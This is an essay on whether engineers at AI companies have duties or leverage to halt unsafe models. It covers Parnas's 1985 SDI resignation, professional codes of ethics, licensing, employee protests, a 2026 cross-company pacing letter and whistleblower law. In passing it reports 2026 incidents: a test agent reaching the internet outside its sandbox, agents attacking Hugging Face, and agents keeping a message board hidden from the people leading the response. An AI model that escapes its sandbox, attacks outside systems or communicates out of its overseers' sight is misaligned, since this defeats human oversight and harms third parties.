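There is little public evidence that safety staff at AI companies have stopped or delayed a model. 80,000 Hours believes that Anthropic's 2023 policy on safeguards for more powerful models influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. Safety staff presumably worked on these policies, but that doesn't show that they held back a model.

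A better candidate is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of Astra 6.1 because the model was unreliable and often failed to follow instructions. Someone had to run the tests that revealed these problems. But there is no public sign that safety staff forced the decision, and a company has commercial reasons not to sell such a product.

Resignations may have had some effect through public opinion. Within a week of Coxon's post, heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to the risks. But the company heads may have been responding to the summer's breaches instead.

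A public outcry did change one decision in 2024, when OpenAI stopped using financial incentives to get departing employees to promise not to criticise it. One of those employees, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he gave up his shares to stay free to speak. But this decision was about how to treat staff, not about whether to build or release a model.

Wiblin says efforts to hold AI companies to account have an impressive record given how little work has gone into them, but he credits journalists and campaigners as well as staff. There seems to be no public case in which a junior engineer persuaded a company to stop a training run or delay a model. Unreported cases may exist, since companies rarely publish their internal arguments.

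## Do engineers have duties or influence of their own?

As far as outsiders can tell, safety staff have seldom changed an AI company's decisions. That is evidence about engineers' influence, but it doesn't settle whether they have a duty to try. Someone who helps build a dangerous system may owe the public something even if the company could easily replace her. Software engineers were arguing about this long before anyone worried about language models, and their best-known case is a resignation in 1985.

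### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", aimed to shoot down missiles in flight. Its computers would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct the weapons. In May 1985 the programme invited David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, to join a panel on this problem. Parnas (1988) recalls in *SDI* that the panel paid $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter.

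*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins its technical argument with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A slightly heavier load bends a beam slightly more, so an engineer who has tested a few loads can predict the effect of those in between, but a program may handle one value correctly and fail disastrously on the next. A program also has too many possible states for anyone to check them all. For example, a program with 60 independent on/off settings has 2⁶⁰ combinations, and testing a billion every second would take about 36 years.

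Parnas explained that people can rely on software because programmers improve it by trial and error, releasing a program and correcting faults as they appear. This was impossible for SDI because nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a nuclear attack, and the war would be over before anyone could fix a bug. The programmers would also have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of the attack. So even if the system worked, nobody could have known beforehand that it would.

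Some of this applies to today's AI models. Nobody can write a complete specification of good behaviour for a model, or rehearse the disaster everyone wants to avoid. But companies can watch their models in daily use and correct them, which SDI's programmers could not have done. The argument is therefore strongest against safeguards that must work the first time.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, some other experts thought Parnas had judged an undeveloped idea too hastily, when the panel's purpose was to explore problems and try to solve them. The official panel's report, the Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), concluded that the computing power and software were within reach. Parnas had already pointed out that nobody on the panel had built real battle-management software and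 that every member stood to profit if the programme continued.

His argument about responsibility took longer to develop. Colleagues had told him they knew the software couldn't be built, but the project should go on because it might pay for good research. In 1985 he called this an obvious moral issue, said he was no expert on such issues, and argued instead that the military was bad at choosing research. Parnas (1987), in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, was blunter about scientists who doubted SDI but defended it as good for their laboratory. According to Stanford University's teaching page *Obligations*, he concluded from the affair that a professional is responsible for her own actions, can't ignore ethical standards, and must make sure she is solving a real problem rather than pleasing her superiors.

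Parnas objected to a promise that he could tell was false and that most voters and politicians had no way to check. He didn't object to weapons as such, and said he might work on them again. His objection is a reason to think that engineers have duties of their own, and it depends on what they know rather than their numbers.

He expected the resignation to end all his military contracts at once, but it didn't. He was also a professor who advised the panel part-time, so he risked much less than an engineer whose income and visa depend on one employer. In December 1985 he told a congressional committee that the country could have no confidence in the software (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*), but the programme continued.

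Parnas had more direct success in an earlier dispute that attracted far less attention. In 1971 the US Navy asked him to review a new computer design, which he found inept. He and scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory spent several years persuading senior officers that it was a waste of money, and the Navy eventually abandoned it. The officers wanted a computer that worked, so a technical argument was enough once they understood it. Engineers probably have the most influence when the flaw they find also defeats the customer's own purpose. OpenAI's decision not to release the unreliable Astra 6.1 may be another example.

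### What the profession's code requires

Software engineers have had a written code since the 1990s. The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, which the society wrote jointly with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), makes the health, safety and welfare of the public the primary concern. Engineers should serve their employer only in ways consistent with the public interest. Several clauses bear on AI:

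- Engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and passes appropriate tests.
- They should disclose any danger to the public that they reasonably believe the software poses, to "appropriate persons or authorities".
- They should report significant social concerns to their employer or client.
- They should keep their employer's secrets where this is consistent with the law and the public interest.

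The code also tells managers not to punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project.

Suppose an engineer sees a test agent on the internet when it should be in a sandbox, as staff at OpenAI did in May 2026. The code clearly requires her to tell her employer. If her managers let the run continue, the code is much less helpful. It doesn't specify whether a regulator, a journalist or an outside evaluator is an appropriate authority, and she must decide for herself when the public interest outweighs a secret. Under the code, she should raise serious breaches of the code itself with the people involved first, unless that is impossible, counterproductive or dangerous.

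A different problem with the clause on approval is that hardly any engineer approves a whole model. One changes the software that feeds in the training data, another speeds up the chips, and a third repairs a test. Each may have good reason to believe that her own change is safe, so the company can end up with a dangerous model even though no engineer has knowingly broken the rule. The clause can't do much to prevent this unless somebody is responsible for the whole system.

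The code says that violations are inconsistent with being a professional software engineer. It sets no penalty for them.

### What a licence adds

Licensed professions can penalize members for bad work. In the United States, the structural plans for a large building generally need a licensed engineer's seal. If the engineer thinks the design is unsafe, she can refuse to seal the plans, and her employer can't have an unlicensed colleague seal them instead. The employer may look for another licensed engineer, but that engineer could lose his licence for sealing bad plans, so he also has a reason to refuse.

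Most programmers have no licence because the law doesn't require one for their work. The US council that sets engineering licensing exams introduced one for software in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The ACM had opposed licensing in 1999, arguing that it was premature and wouldn't make software more reliable. Even in older fields, many US states exempt engineers who design their own employer's products, so someone who designs car parts may not have a licence either.

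The ACM's objection is even harder to answer for AI. A structural engineer can compare a design with known loads and a building code, but there is no agreed method for showing that a frontier model is safe, so an engineer's signature on one would certify very little. Engineers could more reasonably sign a narrower claim, such as that a particular sandbox has no route to the internet. An engineer who had to sign that claim, and could lose her right to practise if she signed carelessly, would be better able to delay a test than one who can only complain.

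### Does reading a code change what engineers do?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They used the ACM's general code for computing professionals, which is separate from the joint code for software engineers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. For each of 11 situations, participants then chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

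Reading the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an inspection. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to write software to cheat a test, 21 who had read the code of ethics and 21 who had not.

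*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) describes the result as showing that such codes have almost no effect, which is a stronger claim than the data support. In the situation about a responsibility to report, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (71%) chose one of the two actions, compared with 33 of the 56 who didn't (59%). The difference is about 12 points with a margin of error of about 18, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to matter. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have found an effect, and that they measured what people said they would do. They also cite studies of other occupations, several of which found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect.

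Having people read a document for a few minutes is also a weak test of a profession's norms. Doctors and structural engineers learn their norms over years, from colleagues who can report violations.

Encouragingly, none of the nineteen students in the experiment who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the cheating software. Students who didn't mention the story were more willing. The experiment didn't assign students to hear about the scandal, so those who recognised it may simply have been better informed or more conscientious to begin with. But if knowing about the scandal did make them less willing, the breaches of 2026 could influence AI engineers more than another revision of a code of ethics would.

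Later evidence doesn't suggest that developers have become more likely to refuse. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a 2024 survey of 421 developers. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security tool that watches citizens. This suggests that many developers have moral doubts about their work and do it anyway, though the survey didn't test a code of ethics and also relied on hypothetical questions.

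### Refusing together

A company can usually replace one engineer who refuses a task, but replacing a large group is harder. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes 150 collective actions by technology workers and argues that staff can be a counterweight to a company's drive for growth and profit.

The best-known employee protest over AI was against Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop working on it, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, but it remained open to other military work.

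The protest ended Google's part in the project, but other contractors continued it, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

Most of those who signed were acting as employees rather than as engineers. Their objection was moral, and a lawyer's or salesperson's signature counted as much as a programmer's. A smaller protest depended more on engineering. According to press reports from June 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed the feature.

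How much leverage engineers have when they refuse to work depends on which engineers refuse. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, and only 12 of them know its training system well enough to run it. If 50 engineers chosen at random walk out, on average fewer than one of the 12 will be among them, and training will continue. Training may stop for weeks if all 12 walk out. Automation could reduce this leverage if AI agents learn to do what the 12 do.

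Maven also showed that a contract can move to a company whose staff object less. In 2026 employees tried to deal with this by organising across companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a joint appeal for limits on military AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to take on an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, and the signatories accused officials of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in".

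### "Pacing the Frontier"

A much larger cross-company letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Willison, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or threaten to stop work.

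The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces a count by company from the first evening, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
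| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are small, but the signatories were prominent, and thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also notes that senior executives were among the signatories. This makes the letter very different from the Maven protest, because when a chief executive signs, staff aren't demanding something their employer opposes, and a junior engineer risks less by joining in.

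It is impossible to say how many people signed the letter as engineers, because SiliconANGLE calls the signatories both "AI researchers" and "tech workers" and the company counts don't separate occupations. The letter had authority because the signatories knew what the companies were building, and researchers, engineers and executives all have that knowledge.

It is hard to tell how much the employees influenced what happened afterwards. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) connects his change of tone with the attack on Hugging Face. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately agree on a framework for pacing. They went further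 than the employees by asking the companies to act themselves rather than wait for tools from the government. The employees probably made such demands easier to voice, but the breaches would have alarmed legislators anyway, and ten weeks is too soon to expect results from an international effort.

### What the law protects

An engineer can lose her job for following her profession's code, unless the law protects her. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, bars developers of frontier models from punishing a covered employee for reporting a danger, or using a contract to prevent the report. To be protected, she must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that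 could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company.

The Act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team would probably qualify, but an engineer who maintains the training software might not, even if she is the first to notice a problem. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is illegal conduct, but training a risky model isn't necessarily illegal.

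The Act's protection also depends on whom she tells. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over her or the power to investigate. It doesn't list journalists or private evaluators such as METR. Whatever the truth about the three researchers OpenAI fired, an employee who takes a warning to an outside safety organisation can't count on the Act's protection.

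The European Union's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers reports to employers and regulators, and public disclosure in limited circumstances. It is broader than California's Act in that it covers people without safety jobs, but they must still be reporting a breach of the law, not a danger the law permits.

### Who is responsible?

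Managers and executives decide what an AI company builds, so they bear most of the responsibility for it. But they can act only on what they know, and the people who led OpenAI's response in July 2026 didn't know about the agents' message board. Engineers can leave decisions to their managers, but they still have to report dangers, because otherwise the managers may not know there is anything to decide.

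It is harder to show that engineers have greater duties than researchers. Researchers also build the systems, and Parnas's reasoning applies to anyone who can tell that a public promise is false. A researcher may notice that a safety result won't hold for a larger model, while an engineer may notice that the sandbox is open or that the harness has counted crashes as failures. Each has a duty to report these problems because she is in a position to see them, not because of her job title.

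A company's ability to replace its staff weakens some of these duties more than others. An engineer who refuses to write code achieves little if a colleague or a coding agent writes it the next day, though she may still have good reason to refuse. But if she reports a fault that nobody else has noticed, her replacement might have missed it too. SDI's official panel finished its work without Parnas, so his absence probably made little difference. His essays and testimony mattered more, because they gave people who knew nothing about software a reason to ask whether anyone could trust it.
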